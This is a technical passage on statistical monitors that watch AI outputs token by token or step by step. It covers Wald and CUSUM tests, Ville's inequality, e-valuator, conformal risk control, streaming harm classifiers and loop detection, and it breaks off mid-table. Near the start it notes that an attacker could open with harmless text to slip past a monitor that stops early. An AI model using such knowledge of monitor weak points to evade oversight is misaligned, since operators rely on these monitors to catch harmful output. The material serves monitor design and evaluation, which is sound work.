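An inspector can accept a batch of shells once the evidence is good enough, because the batch stays the same during sampling. But a model that has written seven harmless tokens may still write something harmful at token 500. In the toy stream, the two-sided test would usually have classified the episode as benign and stopped long before then. An attacker could exploit this by asking the model to begin with a harmless introduction.

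A monitor can avoid the problem by setting A to zero. It then either raises an alarm or keeps running until the episode ends. Statisticians call this a power-one test, because it eventually raises an alarm with probability 1 on an endless stream that is bad from the start. Real episodes end, so its power can be much lower.

With β = 0, the upper boundary in Wald's formula is 1/α. Fischer and Ramdas note that this threshold, unlike the two-sided ones, guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most α. The guarantee follows from Ville's inequality, published in 1939.

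### Ville's inequality

Suppose a detector gives each token only a high or a low score. Benign tokens score high 10% of the time and bad tokens 40% of the time. A high score multiplies the likelihood ratio by 0.4/0.1 = 4, and a low score multiplies it by 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67. On benign text, the average multiplier is

0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 0.67 = 1.

The same is true of any pair of distributions, provided f_0 is the true benign one. Averaging f_1/f_0 over benign scores weights each ratio by f_0. This cancels the denominator and leaves the total probability under f_1, which is 1. The expected value of the running ratio after the next benign token therefore equals its current value.

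A nonnegative quantity that starts at 1 and has this property is called a test martingale. It behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game, where no rule for when to quit can change the expected amount.

Now let a monitor stop as soon as the ratio reaches 1/α, or at token n if it never does. The expected value at that moment is still 1. If P is the chance that the ratio reached 1/α, those episodes alone contribute at least P · (1/α) to the expected value, and the others can't contribute less than zero. So P/α is at most 1, and

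P ≤ α.

The argument works for every n, so the limit holds however long the episode runs, a result known as Ville's inequality. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) derives it in the same two steps, first fixing the expected value at the stopping time and then applying Markov's inequality, which limits how often a nonnegative quantity can be far above its average.

A threshold of 100 therefore limits false alarms to 1% of benign episodes, whether the monitor checks the ratio ten times or a million times. Running a separate 1% test at every token would require a correction for the number of tests, but the likelihood ratio requires none because the derivation already covers every token at which the ratio could cross the threshold. Later checks also add very little risk. After 100 benign tokens in the toy stream, the log of the ratio is near −50, and the probability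 that it ever reaches ln(100), or 4.6, is at most e^(−54.6).

The guarantee extends beyond likelihood ratios. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, define an e-value as a nonnegative statistic whose expected value under the null hypothesis is at most 1. An e-process is a running measure of evidence that is an e-value no matter when monitoring stops. Every test martingale is an e-process, and rejecting the null when any e-process reaches 1/α keeps the probability of a false rejection at or below α.

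Overshoot makes the threshold somewhat cautious. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes the inequality as quite tight in practice and overshoot as the main source of slack. In the toy stream, the false-alarm rate at a threshold of 100 would be about 0.56% instead of 1%. Fischer and Ramdas recover some of the difference by capping the ratio at 1/α, which never affects a decision, and then multiplying each new factor by the largest number that keeps the expected value at 1. Their version never raises an alarm later than the original test.

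### The toy stream and the wrong alternative

If every token in the toy stream has the weak shift from the start, the sum gains 0.5 per token on average and would reach the threshold of 4.6 after about 9 tokens. Overshoot raises the average to between 10 and 11 tokens. CUSUM needed about 23 tokens, because its threshold of 11.5 also allows for a failure that begins at any of 1,000 tokens.

If a weak 50-token passage instead follows 500 benign tokens, a sum without resets misses it, because the benign tokens bring the sum to about −250 and the passage adds only about 25. For an even chance of detection, the passage would have to begin within roughly the first 40 tokens. The single strong token adds about 5.5, so the test catches it about 82% of the time if it is the first token and almost never if it comes after the first 20.

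The problem is the test's alternative hypothesis. The ratio compares "every token is benign" with "every token is bad", and an episode with 500 benign tokens followed by 50 bad ones fits the first description better. Likelihood ratios work well when the alternative describes the failure the operator wants to detect.

One such alternative is "benign except for 50 consecutive tokens, starting at token k". A 1,000-token episode has 951 possible values of k, each with its own likelihood ratio, and the monitor can average these ratios. Each ratio has an expected value of 1 on benign text, so the average does too, and the alarm threshold stays at 100. *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also recommends averaging likelihood ratios over the plausible departures to catch players who depart from an agreed strategy in an unknown way.

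The ratio for the true onset has a weight of 1/951 in the average, so on its own it must reach 95,100 to trigger an alarm. The log of that value is 11.46, almost exactly the CUSUM threshold from the previous section. The monitor therefore detects the weak passage at least 97% of the time, after about 23 tokens, wherever it begins.

An operator who also wants to detect isolated spikes can give half the weight to the 951 passages and half to 1,000 alternatives in which a single token has a mean score of 6. The table shows how the choice of alternative changes what this kind of test detects, with the threshold fixed at 100.

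| Assumed alternative | Weak passage from token 1 | Weak passage from token 501 | Strong token at 501 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every token is bad | over 99% | almost never | almost never |
| 50 bad tokens, unknown onset | at least 97% | at least 97% | rarely |
| Half weight on passages, half on single spikes | at least 96% | at least 96% | at least 83% |

Adding alternatives requires little extra evidence, because the amount needed grows only with the logarithm of their number. But the operator still has to know the score distributions and list the failures in advance. E-valuator is meant to learn both from examples.

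### Learning the ratio from verifier scores

In *E-valuator*, Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025) study agents that answer questions through a series of actions, such as tool calls or reasoning steps, called a trajectory. After each action, a verifier estimates how likely the agent is to succeed. The monitor must decide as early as possible whether the trajectory will end in a wrong answer. Here, a benign episode is one that ends in a correct answer, and scores are reversed from the paper's, so a higher score means failure is more likely.

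The statistic after step t is

M_t = p_bad(s_1, ..., s_t) / p_benign(s_1, ..., s_t),

where each p is the joint density of all the scores so far. Joint densities allow the scores to depend on one another and to change character from step to step, so the test doesn't need Wald's assumption of independence. M_t is still a test martingale on benign episodes. Among all e-processes it also has the highest expected logarithm on bad episodes, which is the paper's reason for choosing it.

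The two densities are unknown, so e-valuator estimates their ratio with a classifier, as Itkin's learned CUSUM did. It divides the classifier's estimated odds of failure by the prior odds, which are the odds before any scores are observed. Suppose 60% of an agent's runs succeed, so the prior odds of failure are 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. If the classifier estimates a 75% chance of failure from the first three scores, the odds are 3 and the estimated ratio is 3/0.67 = 4.5. Sadhuka and colleagues train a separate logistic regression for each step, using all scores up to that step.

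Dividing by the prior odds matters because a well-calibrated verifier doesn't by itself control false alarms. The paper illustrates this with a verifier that gives 99% of runs a 0.5% chance of success and the other 1% a 50% chance, and is right on average about both groups. A monitor raises an alarm whenever the estimated chance of success is below 1%. Out of 100,000 runs, 99,000 are in the first group, and 495 of them succeed. The other 1,000 are in the second group, and 500 of them succeed. The monitor flags every run in the first group, so it raises false alarms on 495 of the 995 successful runs, or about 50%.

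A run's length can also affect the learned ratio. The classifier for step t trains only on runs that lasted at least t steps, but the prior odds come from all runs. If 40% of failures and 10% of successes reach step 10, reaching that step multiplies the estimated ratio by about 4, whatever the verifier's scores are. This is legitimate evidence of failure as long as failures keep running longer than successes. If users started giving the agent longer tasks, the same effect would cause false alarms on runs that are going well.

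### Why estimated ratios void the guarantee

Ville's inequality requires the statistic's expected value to be at most 1 on successful runs. The true likelihood ratio meets this condition, but a learned one may not. The risk is greatest for small α. Limiting false alarms to 1% means setting the alarm threshold at a ratio of 100, and a few hundred training runs will contain hardly any successes with scores that suspicious, so the classifier has to extrapolate.

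The first version of the paper also tested the monitor on public chess games, with the engine Stockfish as the verifier. The monitor had to detect games that White would not win. With the threshold at 1/α, the false-alarm rate exceeded α when α was small. Sadhuka and colleagues attribute this to errors in the estimated ratios over long games, which often last more than 50 moves.

On short runs, the monitor more often has the opposite problem and raises fewer false alarms than α allows. The threshold 1/α limits false alarms even if a run never ends, but agents answering medical questions from the MedQA dataset took an average of 2.4 steps. With α = 0.5, the monitor flagged only 4.5% of their successful runs. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, runs averaged 4.7 steps and the monitor flagged 21% of the successful ones. The rates are low because most successful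 runs end while the ratio is still between zero and the threshold.

A variant called randomised Ville tries to use the part of the false-alarm allowance α that the ordinary 1/α rule leaves unused. When a run ends without an alarm, the monitor draws a random number Z between 0 and 1 and raises a late alarm if the final ratio is at least Z/α. For a true likelihood ratio, the total false-alarm rate stays within α. With the learned ratios, the rate stayed within α on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, but not on the harder MMLU-Pro and AIME datasets. The slack in the ordinary rule can therefore hide estimation errors that appear when a monitor tries to use the whole allowance.

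### Setting the threshold from benign runs

Sadhuka and colleagues fix this by choosing the threshold from data. They divide the calibration set in two, train the classifiers on one half, and apply the resulting monitor to the successful runs in the other half. For each of these runs, they record only the highest value of the estimated ratio, because that value alone determines whether the run triggers a false alarm.

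Simply choosing the threshold that 20% of these maxima exceed would give a false-alarm rate near 20%, but about half the time the true rate would be higher. The method adds a margin. The operator chooses δ, the acceptable chance that an unlucky calibration set leads to a rate above α. With the n maxima in ascending order, the threshold is the k-th value, where k is the smallest number for which

P(Binomial(n, 1 − α) ≥ k) ≤ δ.

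For example, suppose we have 20 benign runs, with α = 20% and δ = 10%, and the five highest maxima are 1.9, 2.2, 2.7, 3.1 and 6.4. Let q be the true value that 20% of all benign runs exceed. A threshold below q is too low.

- The second-highest maximum falls below q only if at most one of the 20 runs exceeds q. The chance of that is 0.8^20 + 20 × 0.2 × 0.8^19, or 6.9%, which is within the 10% limit.
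- The third-highest falls below q if at most two runs exceed it, which has a chance of 20.6%. That is too risky.

The threshold is therefore 3.1. The run in the earlier example, with an estimated ratio of 4.5, would trigger an alarm at this threshold but not at the theoretical threshold of 1/α = 5.

With too few benign runs, even the highest of their maximum values isn't a safe enough threshold, so the method sets the threshold to infinity and never raises an alarm. A finite threshold requires at least ln(δ)/ln(1 − α) benign runs, rounded up. The table illustrates this for a false-alarm limit of α = 1% with δ = 5%.

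| Benign calibration runs | Threshold | Share of calibration runs above it |
|---|---|---|
| 298 or fewer | infinite | none |
| 299 | the highest maximum | none |
| 1,000 | the fifth-highest | 0.4% |
| 10,000 | the 84th-highest | 0.83% |

The proof works for any statistic computed from the scores, including a badly estimated likelihood ratio, because each run contributes a single number and only the runs have to be independent. Scores within a run can be correlated in any way. The guarantee thus comes from calibrating on whole runs, and the likelihood ratio helps catch more failures at a given false-alarm rate. The main requirement is that deployed runs resemble the calibration runs.

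### Results on six datasets

The experiments covered three sets of mathematics problems (GSM8k, MATH and AIME) and three of general, medical and professional questions (HotpotQA, MedQA and MMLU-Pro). The agents were two systems that use tools, Aviary and OctoTools, and the reasoning model Claude Sonnet 4. Claude Haiku 3.5 scored the tool-using systems by writing a probability after each call. A process-reward model, trained to judge individual reasoning steps, scored Claude Sonnet 4. These verifiers were weak, with average AUROCs from 0.59 to 0.70.

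Across its two versions, the paper compares e-valuator with the raw scores, with recalibrated scores, with randomised Ville and with a Bonferroni test, which multiplies the threshold 1/α by the maximum number of steps. The Bonferroni test kept false alarms within budget but was even more cautious than the 1/α rule. The most informative comparison is with raw scores whose threshold comes from the same order-statistic method, because it shows what the density ratio adds. On HotpotQA with α = 0.4, the results were:

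| Monitor | Benign runs flagged | Failing runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| E-valuator with a calibrated threshold | 31% | 78% |
| Raw scores with a calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |
| Raw scores, alarm when the estimated chance of success is below α | 60% | 84% |

E-valuator caught more than twice as many failures as the calibrated raw scores, but it also raised more than twice as many false alarms. The raw scores used only 12 points of a 40-point false-alarm budget. This may be because a model asked to write a probability often gives one of a few round numbers, so many runs have the same score and the threshold can move only in large jumps.

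A fairer comparison mixes the two raw-score monitors to match e-valuator's false-alarm rate. Applying the looser one to a random 40% of runs and the stricter one to the rest would flag 31% of benign runs, as e-valuator does, and catch about 55% of failures. E-valuator catches 78%, so the density ratio still has a large advantage on this dataset. However, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, dispute that the density ratio generally outperforms a single calibrated threshold, as the next section explains.

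E-valuator also stopped failing runs sooner. On HotpotQA at the same α, it took an average of 3.2 steps from the start of a run, compared with 4.3 for the calibrated raw scores. It was slower only on AIME, where it caught more failures. Because the labels apply to whole runs, these figures don't measure the delay between an agent's mistake and the alarm. On MATH, many alarms came right after the first step, so the monitor may partly be detecting problems that are too hard for the agent, before any mistake has occurred.

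Stopping runs early saves tokens but loses some correct answers. Without a monitor, the agent solved 58% of the MATH problems using 333,283 tokens. With e-valuator, it solved 50% using 269,755 tokens, 81% as many. Monitoring with the raw or recalibrated scores took more than 95% of the tokens to reach the same accuracy, because these methods tended to stop failing runs late. On MMLU-Pro, e-valuator reached 50% accuracy with 233,324 tokens, while both alternatives took more than 250,000.

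On MATH, skipping a random 19% of the problems would also save about 19% of the tokens, and the agent would still solve about 47% of the full set. E-valuator's gain over random skipping is therefore about three percentage points. The saved tokens would be more useful if the operator used them for new attempts at the abandoned problems. Sadhuka and colleagues suggest this extension but did not test it.

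At these loose settings, 100 labelled runs on MATH were enough to keep false alarms within budget on average, although the results varied more from one sample to another. Replacing logistic regression with a support vector machine, another standard classifier, made little difference. But a 40% budget lets the monitor stop up to two in five runs that would have succeeded. That may be tolerable when the agent can try again. A monitor that interrupts users needs a budget closer to 1%, which requires the ratio to be accurate for very rare score histories.

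### From a few steps to thousands of tokens

Training a classifier for every step is practical when runs last three or five steps, but a classifier for token 1,000 would have 1,000 scores as inputs and perhaps a few hundred training examples. E-valuator trains new classifiers only up to the last step for which the calibration set contains both successes and failures. After that it reuses the final classifier, which doesn't take later scores as inputs, so a failure that begins after that step can't raise an alarm, much as in Wald's test after a benign verdict.

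Logistic regression is also poorly suited to failures that can begin anywhere. In the toy stream, a weak passage at a random position makes nearly every token equally informative, so the regression would weight all scores about equally. That would be close to a plain average, which caught the passage only 23% of the time even with a single check at the end. The true likelihood ratio for this failure is an average over 951 possible onsets, which no weighted sum of the scores can reproduce.

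Sadhuka and colleagues suggest assuming that each score depends only on the few before it. The monitor could then learn one ratio for each new score and multiply the ratios together, as Wald did. This would require far less data, but small errors in the ratios would compound. If the learned ratio averaged 1.01 instead of 1 on benign tokens, the expected value of the product after 1,000 independent tokens would be about 21,000. The threshold 1/α would then no longer guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most α, and the operator would again have to calibrate on complete benign episodes.

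## The CRC monitor: one calibrated threshold against sequential tests

If calibration on complete benign episodes has to supply the guarantee anyway, the likelihood ratio may not be worth estimating. In July 2026, Schirmer and colleagues tested a monitor that leaves it out. A verifier scores the output after every step, and the monitor raises an alarm at the first score above a fixed threshold b. Anthropic's first streaming classifier used the same rule. The new part is the method for choosing b, called conformal risk control (CRC), which gives a guarantee about whole episodes. (The paper's scores measure safety, so its alarms come from low scores. With the sign reversed, high scores are suspicious as usual.)

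### One observation per episode

As with e-valuator's calibrated threshold, each of the n benign calibration episodes contributes one observation, its highest score, and so does a new benign episode. The method therefore needs no correction for repeated checks.

The method assumes that the episodes are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the calibration episodes and the new one is equally likely. Independent episodes from a single source meet this condition. The new episode's maximum is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. If b is the k-th highest calibration maximum, the new episode triggers a false alarm only if its maximum ranks among the top k of all n + 1, which has probability at most k/(n + 1).

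Let A(b) be the number of calibration maxima above b. For a false-alarm limit α, the CRC rule is to choose the lowest b for which

(A(b) + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1 in the numerator allows for the worst case, in which the new episode is a false alarm. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, proved that the same approach works for any bounded loss that never increases as the system becomes more cautious. For a yes-or-no loss such as a false alarm, it reduces to split conformal prediction, an older method. If ties between maxima are impossible, the average false-alarm rate is also at least α − 1/(n + 1), so it is close to α when n is large.

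Suppose an operator has 20 benign responses and accepts false alarms on 20% of episodes. The five highest maxima are 0.31, 0.38, 0.44, 0.62 and 0.91.

- At b = 0.31, four maxima lie above the threshold, and (4 + 1)/21 is 23.8%, which is too high.
- At b = 0.38, three lie above it, and (3 + 1)/21 is 19.0%, which is within the limit.

The threshold is therefore 0.38. A new response with scores of 0.12, 0.40 and 0.25 would trigger an alarm at the second step. Without the added 1, the operator would have chosen 0.31, because four out of 20 is exactly 20%, and the false-alarm rate would have averaged 23.8%.

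### Average and high-probability guarantees

According to the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the CRC guarantee is an average over both the calibration data and the new case. An operator has only one calibration set, which may be unlucky. In the example, the true false-alarm rate at the chosen threshold has a 41% chance of being above 20%, although its average over all possible calibration sets is 19%.

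Schirmer and colleagues also test a stricter rule called UCB (upper confidence bound). Like e-valuator's calibrated threshold, it keeps the true false-alarm rate at or below α for all but a fraction δ of calibration sets. It computes an upper limit on the true rate at each threshold and picks the lowest threshold whose limit is at most α. With δ = 10%, e-valuator's calculation would set the threshold for the 20 responses at the second-highest maximum, 0.62, so the response above would not trigger an alarm.

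The UCB monitor uses the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, which holds for any loss from 0 to 1, while e-valuator uses the exact binomial calculation. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021) recommends the exact calculation when the loss is always 0 or 1, as it is here. The difference is small. With 1,000 benign episodes, α = 1% and δ = 5%, the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound allows three calibration maxima above the threshold and the exact calculation allows four.

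The table shows where each guarantee puts the threshold for a 1% limit, using the exact calculation for the high-probability rule.

| Benign calibration episodes | Threshold for control on average (CRC) | Threshold for control with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | highest maximum | infinite |
| 299 | third-highest | highest |
| 1,000 | tenth-highest | fifth-highest |
| 10,000 | 100th-highest | 84th-highest |

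With 99 episodes, CRC gives a usable but unreliable threshold. About one calibration set in seven would lead to a true false-alarm rate above 2%, twice the limit.

An operator can also apply CRC to bad episodes to limit the share that the monitor misses. Given n bad calibration episodes, the operator picks the highest threshold for which (misses + 1) / (n + 1) is within the limit. That threshold also determines the false alarm rate. Schirmer and colleagues found that this kept misses within the limit on mathematics problems, but strict limits led to many false alarms. A single threshold can't guarantee low rates of both misses and false alarms unless the verifier separates good and bad episodes well enough. Sadhuka and colleagues note that swapping e-valuator's two hypotheses would also control misses, but the test would then measure evidence that a run is succeeding.

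The guarantee on misses requires that lowering the threshold never turns a catch into a miss. This holds if any alarm in a bad episode counts as a catch, but not if an alarm before the onset counts as a miss, as in Itkin's hallucination tests. A lower threshold can then trigger the alarm too early. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, without this condition, the rule can exceed its limit by almost any amount. They fix this by replacing each episode's loss at a given threshold with the largest loss at that threshold or any lower one.

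### Splitting the budget over steps

The traditional way to handle repeated checks is the Bonferroni correction, which gives each of the T steps its own threshold and an equal share, α/T, of the false-alarm budget.

Jing, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, compared this split with calibrating the maximum. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step, and the monitor had to detect early whether the final image would copy a training image. To get a finite threshold, calibrating the maximum at level α requires at least 1/α − 1 benign calibration episodes, while splitting α evenly across T steps requires at least T/α − 1. For 18 steps and a 5% limit, these minimums are 19 and 359 episodes.

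The gap is far larger for text. With 10,000-token episodes and a 1% limit, calibrating a threshold on the maximum still requires only 99 benign episodes, while calibrating a separate threshold for each token requires 999,999. If every episode were full length, that would be about a million tokens versus ten billion.

The split also leaves part of the budget unused when neighbouring scores are correlated. Jing and colleagues tested two scores at a 5% limit, using 383 calibration episodes. The split raised false alarms on 2.1% and 1.7% of new benign episodes, while the maximum raised them on 4.4% and 5.0%. Both methods caught more than 99% of copied images, but for one of the scores the maximum raised alarms roughly one denoising step earlier. Detection rates were high partly because the researchers had made the test easier by excluding the 17,015 of 25,000 images that were neither clear copies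 nor clearly original.

On the toy stream, where scores are independent and the benign distribution is known, both methods set the threshold at about 4.26. Calibrating the maximum helps when scores are dependent, and it needs less calibration data.

### A verifier trained to read unfinished text

A monitor that applies one threshold to raw scores depends heavily on the verifier. In one test, Schirmer and colleagues used the Streaming Content Monitor, a verifier designed for streaming that Li, Sheng and colleagues introduced in *From Judgment to Interference* (2025). Li and colleagues wanted to avoid the common mismatch of training a classifier on complete responses and then running it on unfinished ones.

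Training on individual tokens requires token labels, so Li and colleagues built FineHarm, a set of about 29,000 prompts and responses, 12,837 of them harmful. A language model labelled each sentence as harmful or harmless. In harmful sentences, they then labelled content words such as nouns, verbs and adjectives as harmful, and function words such as prepositions as harmless. This is crude, because a harmless noun in a harmful sentence gets a harmful label. But a verifier trained on these labels did better than verifiers trained with two other labelling methods. One marked words to which a safety-trained model gave a much lower probability than an uncensored model did, and the other marked words that GPT-4o-mini deleted to make the response harmless.

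The verifier is a Qwen2.5 language model with two outputs. One scores every token, while the other reads the last token's internal state and judges the whole response. The training loss has a term for each and a third that links them:

−ln(1 − c_whole + c_whole · c_max),

where c_whole is the estimated probability that the response is harmful and c_max is the highest token score. If c_whole is 0.9 but no token scores above 0.2, the penalty is 1.27. If the highest token score rises to 0.9, the penalty falls to 0.09. This encourages the verifier to give at least one token a high score in any response it considers harmful. The term does little in the opposite case. A response with c_whole = 0.1 and c_max = 0.9 incurs a penalty of only 0.01, so the token labels have to teach the verifier not to flag benign text. After training, the operator discards the whole-response output and uses only the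 token scores.

Li and colleagues compared the 1.5-billion-parameter version with a model of the same size trained only on complete responses. That model's average F1 score was 98.2 on finished responses but fell to 87.8 on unfinished ones, with false alarms on 21% of benign responses. The streaming verifier scored 97.9 (92.5 without the linking term), with false alarms on 2.1% of benign responses. It caught 98.0% of harmful responses and stopped them after 18% of their tokens on average. Early detection may be easier on this dataset than elsewhere, because almost half the sentences in its harmful responses are harmful and the harmful words are spread evenly throughout.

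Their own stopping rule raises an alarm once k tokens, not necessarily consecutive, have scored at least θ. They used k = 4 and θ = 0.6 for this version. Raising k from 1 to 10 increased precision, the share of alarms that were correct, from about 0.84 to 0.98, but lowered the share of harmful responses caught from about 0.99 to 0.91. Because the count never resets, occasional scoring errors can add up to a false alarm in a long benign response. Whole-episode calibration can also correct for this. Four tokens have reached θ exactly when the fourth-highest score has, so an operator can record the fourth-highest score of each benign episode and choose the threshold as before.

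### The comparison with e-valuator

Schirmer and colleagues compared CRC and UCB with both versions of e-valuator, one with the theoretical threshold 1/α and one with a calibrated threshold. All four monitors received the same verifier scores and the same calibration set. The tests covered three kinds of output:

- **MATH.** Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral-7B solved mathematics problems step by step, with success rates of 90% and 26%. A Qwen model trained to judge reasoning steps supplied the scores.
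- **FineHarm.** The 1.5-billion-parameter streaming verifier scored single responses token by token.
- **Anthropic's red-teaming conversations.** Llama Guard, a general safety classifier, scored the conversation so far at each turn. The labels recorded whether people had succeeded in getting harmful answers from the model.

Every monitor kept false alarms within the limit except e-valuator with the 1/α threshold. It exceeded limits of 5% and 10% on Mistral's solutions, probably because of errors in the estimated ratio, as in Sadhuka and colleagues' tests.

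On MATH, the fairest comparison is between UCB and the calibrated e-valuator, since both give high-probability guarantees, and they caught similar shares of wrong solutions. CRC caught more than UCB, as its looser guarantee allows. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives approximate figures for a 20% false-alarm limit but doesn't specify which version of e-valuator they describe. Positions in the table show how much of the episode was complete at the alarm, measured from the start rather than from the onset. The last column is calculated from the others and counts each miss as an episode that ran to its end.

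| Test | Bad episodes caught, CRC / e-valuator | Position of alarm when caught, CRC / e-valuator | Position over all bad episodes, CRC / e-valuator |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Mistral-7B | 80% / 80% | 35% / 40% | 48% / 52% |
| MATH, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% / 76% | 40% / 49% | 55% / 61% |
| FineHarm | 99.5% / 99.5% | 14% / 14% | 14% / 14% |
| Red-teaming conversations | 32% / 54% | 26% / 55% | 76% / 76% |

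Schirmer and colleagues emphasise that their monitor raises alarms earlier, but they measure delay only among the bad episodes each monitor caught. On the red-teaming conversations, CRC's alarms came on average 26% of the way through the conversation and e-valuator's 55%. But e-valuator caught many conversations that CRC missed, and late catches raise its average. Over all bad conversations, caught or missed, the two monitors let through the same share of the conversation. On MATH, CRC keeps a small lead of four to six percentage points.

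We can learn little from FineHarm about which rule is better because the verifier is so accurate on this dataset. Li and colleagues had already caught 98% of harmful responses with false alarms on only 2% of benign ones, so almost any sensible rule would do well if allowed a 20% false alarm rate. Harmful responses are longer, averaging 416 words against 216 for benign ones, but length explains only a small part of the result. A monitor that flagged words at random, with false alarms on 20% of benign responses, would catch about 35% of the harmful ones.

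### Why e-valuator's own tests favoured the ratio

Sadhuka and colleagues had earlier tested almost the same monitor, a raw-score threshold calibrated on whole runs, with less favourable results. It controlled false alarms on all six of their datasets but never caught more failures than e-valuator, and on HotpotQA it caught fewer than half as many. On MATH, with a 30% false-alarm limit, e-valuator took an average of 5.5 steps to stop a failing run, while every competing method took at least 6.8. Both papers include MATH, so the choice of dataset can't fully explain the disagreement.

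Although they are described differently, CRC and e-valuator both apply one calibrated threshold to the maximum of a score. CRC uses the verifier's raw score, and e-valuator uses the probability of failure that a small classifier estimates from the history of raw scores. E-valuator's ratio is the estimated odds of failure multiplied by a constant. Because odds increase with probability, a calibrated threshold on the ratio is equivalent to one on the estimated probability.

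The new score helps only if the history contains information that the latest raw score lacks. Suppose a verifier's score at each step were exactly the probability of failure, given everything the agent had written so far. Earlier scores would then add nothing, since the latest score already reflects the earlier text. With the same calibration episodes and the same rule for choosing the threshold, the two monitors would raise alarms at the same steps.

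Sadhuka and colleagues' verifiers were far from this ideal. On MATH, the verifier had an AUROC of 0.69, and its stated probabilities differed from actual success rates by an average of 18 percentage points. Schirmer and colleagues' MATH verifier was much stronger. Monitors using it caught more than 90% of Mistral's wrong solutions at a 30% false-alarm limit, which implies an episode-level AUROC of at least about 0.8 for a typical ROC curve. The red-teaming result fits the same explanation, because Llama Guard was not trained for this task and the calibrated e-valuator caught the largest number of harmful conversations.

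But tracking past scores can't make up for scores that carry little information. Schirmer and colleagues also replaced the MATH verifier with the log-probabilities that Mistral gave its own tokens, scoring each step by its least likely token. These log-probabilities take almost no extra computation, while a verifier requires running a second model at every step. At a false-alarm limit of about 30%, all four monitors caught only around half of the wrong solutions, compared with over 90% with the verifier. Stopping 30% of solutions at random would catch 30% of the wrong ones. Neither E-valuator's classifiers nor measures based on the model's full next-token distribution raised detection to the verifier's level.

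Differences in calibration also affect comparisons between the papers. To keep the average false-alarm rate within α, Sadhuka and colleagues limited the rate to 0.9α and allowed a 0.1α chance of exceeding that limit. With 200 benign calibration runs and α = 20%, this permits 24 maxima above the threshold, whereas CRC permits 39. All the labelled runs can also be used to choose the threshold for a calibrated raw score, while e-valuator needs half of them for its classifiers. However, Sadhuka and colleagues used the same strict settings for raw scores and ratios in their own comparison, so strictness alone doesn't explain why the raw scores did worse.

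The papers also measure speed differently. Sadhuka and colleagues average the number of steps over failing runs, apparently including those that end without an alarm. A monitor that catches more failures therefore gets a lower average even if its alarms come no sooner. It would not have this advantage under Schirmer and colleagues' measure.

The evidence shows that a simple threshold can control false alarms over whole episodes without an e-process. In these tests, estimating likelihood ratios added little or no power when the verifier was trained to judge partial outputs, but sometimes helped considerably when the verifier was weaker. An operator can easily check whether it helps by calibrating both monitors on the same labelled episodes. The published comparisons use loose false-alarm limits, between 5% and 50% in Schirmer and colleagues' log-probability test, so they don't show which monitor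 would catch more at the 1% limit that might be needed if alarms interrupt users.

### Length, content and position

The CRC threshold, like any calibrated threshold, is reliable only for benign episodes similar to those in the calibration set. If episodes in the toy stream grow from 1,000 tokens to 10,000, the threshold of 4.26 gives false alarms on about 10% of them instead of 1%. The operator then has to calibrate on longer episodes or set separate thresholds for different maximum lengths.

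False alarm rates can also differ by topic, even when the overall mix of traffic stays constant. Suppose one benign conversation in ten is about biology. If the monitor falsely flags 8% of those and 0.2% of the others, its overall false alarm rate is 0.98%, which meets a 1% limit, but biology conversations are interrupted 40 times as often as the rest. Preventing this requires a separate threshold for biology, calibrated on enough labelled biology conversations.

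A single threshold is also the same at every position in the episode, a limitation Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge. Verifiers may score the opening of a response differently from its end. Suppose benign scores in the toy stream average 2 over the first 100 tokens, because the verifier is still uncertain, and 0 afterwards. Keeping false alarms at 1% then requires raising the threshold from 4.26 to about 5.72, which lowers the monitor's chance of catching a strong token later in the episode from 96% to 61%.

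Schirmer and colleagues suggest separate thresholds for each step, chosen by a more advanced method than Bonferroni. A simpler option is to estimate the typical benign score at each position, subtract it, and calibrate the maximum of the adjusted scores. In the example, this restores the original threshold and the 96% detection rate. The guarantee still holds if the operator estimates the typical scores from episodes not used for calibration, because the scoring method is then fixed before calibration. E-valuator makes a similar adjustment by training a different classifier for each step. Either way, late positions are the hardest to correct, because few benign episodes last long enough to provide scores there.

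## Repetition loops: betting-based alarms and warning before the failure

Most tests in the last two sections used labels for whole episodes, so they could not show whether an alarm came before or after the failure began. That is easier to measure with repetition loops, in which a model repeats a phrase, an argument or a string of digits until its token budget runs out. An annotator can mark the first token of the first cycle as the onset.

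In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) provoked loops with 700 problems, such as long divisions and logical paradoxes. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, looped on 62% of them, and Claude Opus 4.1 on 5% to 7%. Loops were much rarer on ordinary benchmark questions. Before a model got stuck repeating sentences, it had often been repeating the same ideas in different words. A monitor that reads the model's activations might therefore be able to raise an alarm before the wording repeats.

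### Betting on repetition

In July 2026, Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues, in *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models*, described a loop detector for quantised models, which store their weights at reduced numerical precision to save memory. It needs no training. Each token gets the score

a_t = min(1, 0.7 · r_t + 0.3 · u_t),

where r_t measures how much of the recent text consists of recurring word sequences, and u_t measures how sharply the model's uncertainty has just risen. In a tight loop r_t is close to 1 and u_t close to 0, so the score is about 0.7.

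The detector then bets against the hypothesis that the response is healthy. Each token multiplies the evidence by

1 + λ(a_t − μ_0),

where μ_0 is the highest average score expected of healthy text and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bet. Scores above μ_0 increase the evidence and scores below it reduce the evidence. A likelihood ratio requires the full distribution of scores on good and bad text, but this bet requires only a limit on the healthy average.

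The detector also resets the evidence to 1 whenever it falls below 1. On the log scale, this is the CUSUM rule with the logarithm of the betting factor in place of the log-likelihood ratio. The table shows two healthy tokens followed by three from a loop. It uses μ_0 = 0.41, as in the paper, and λ = 0.5, chosen for illustration.

| Token | Score | Betting factor | Raw product | With the floor |
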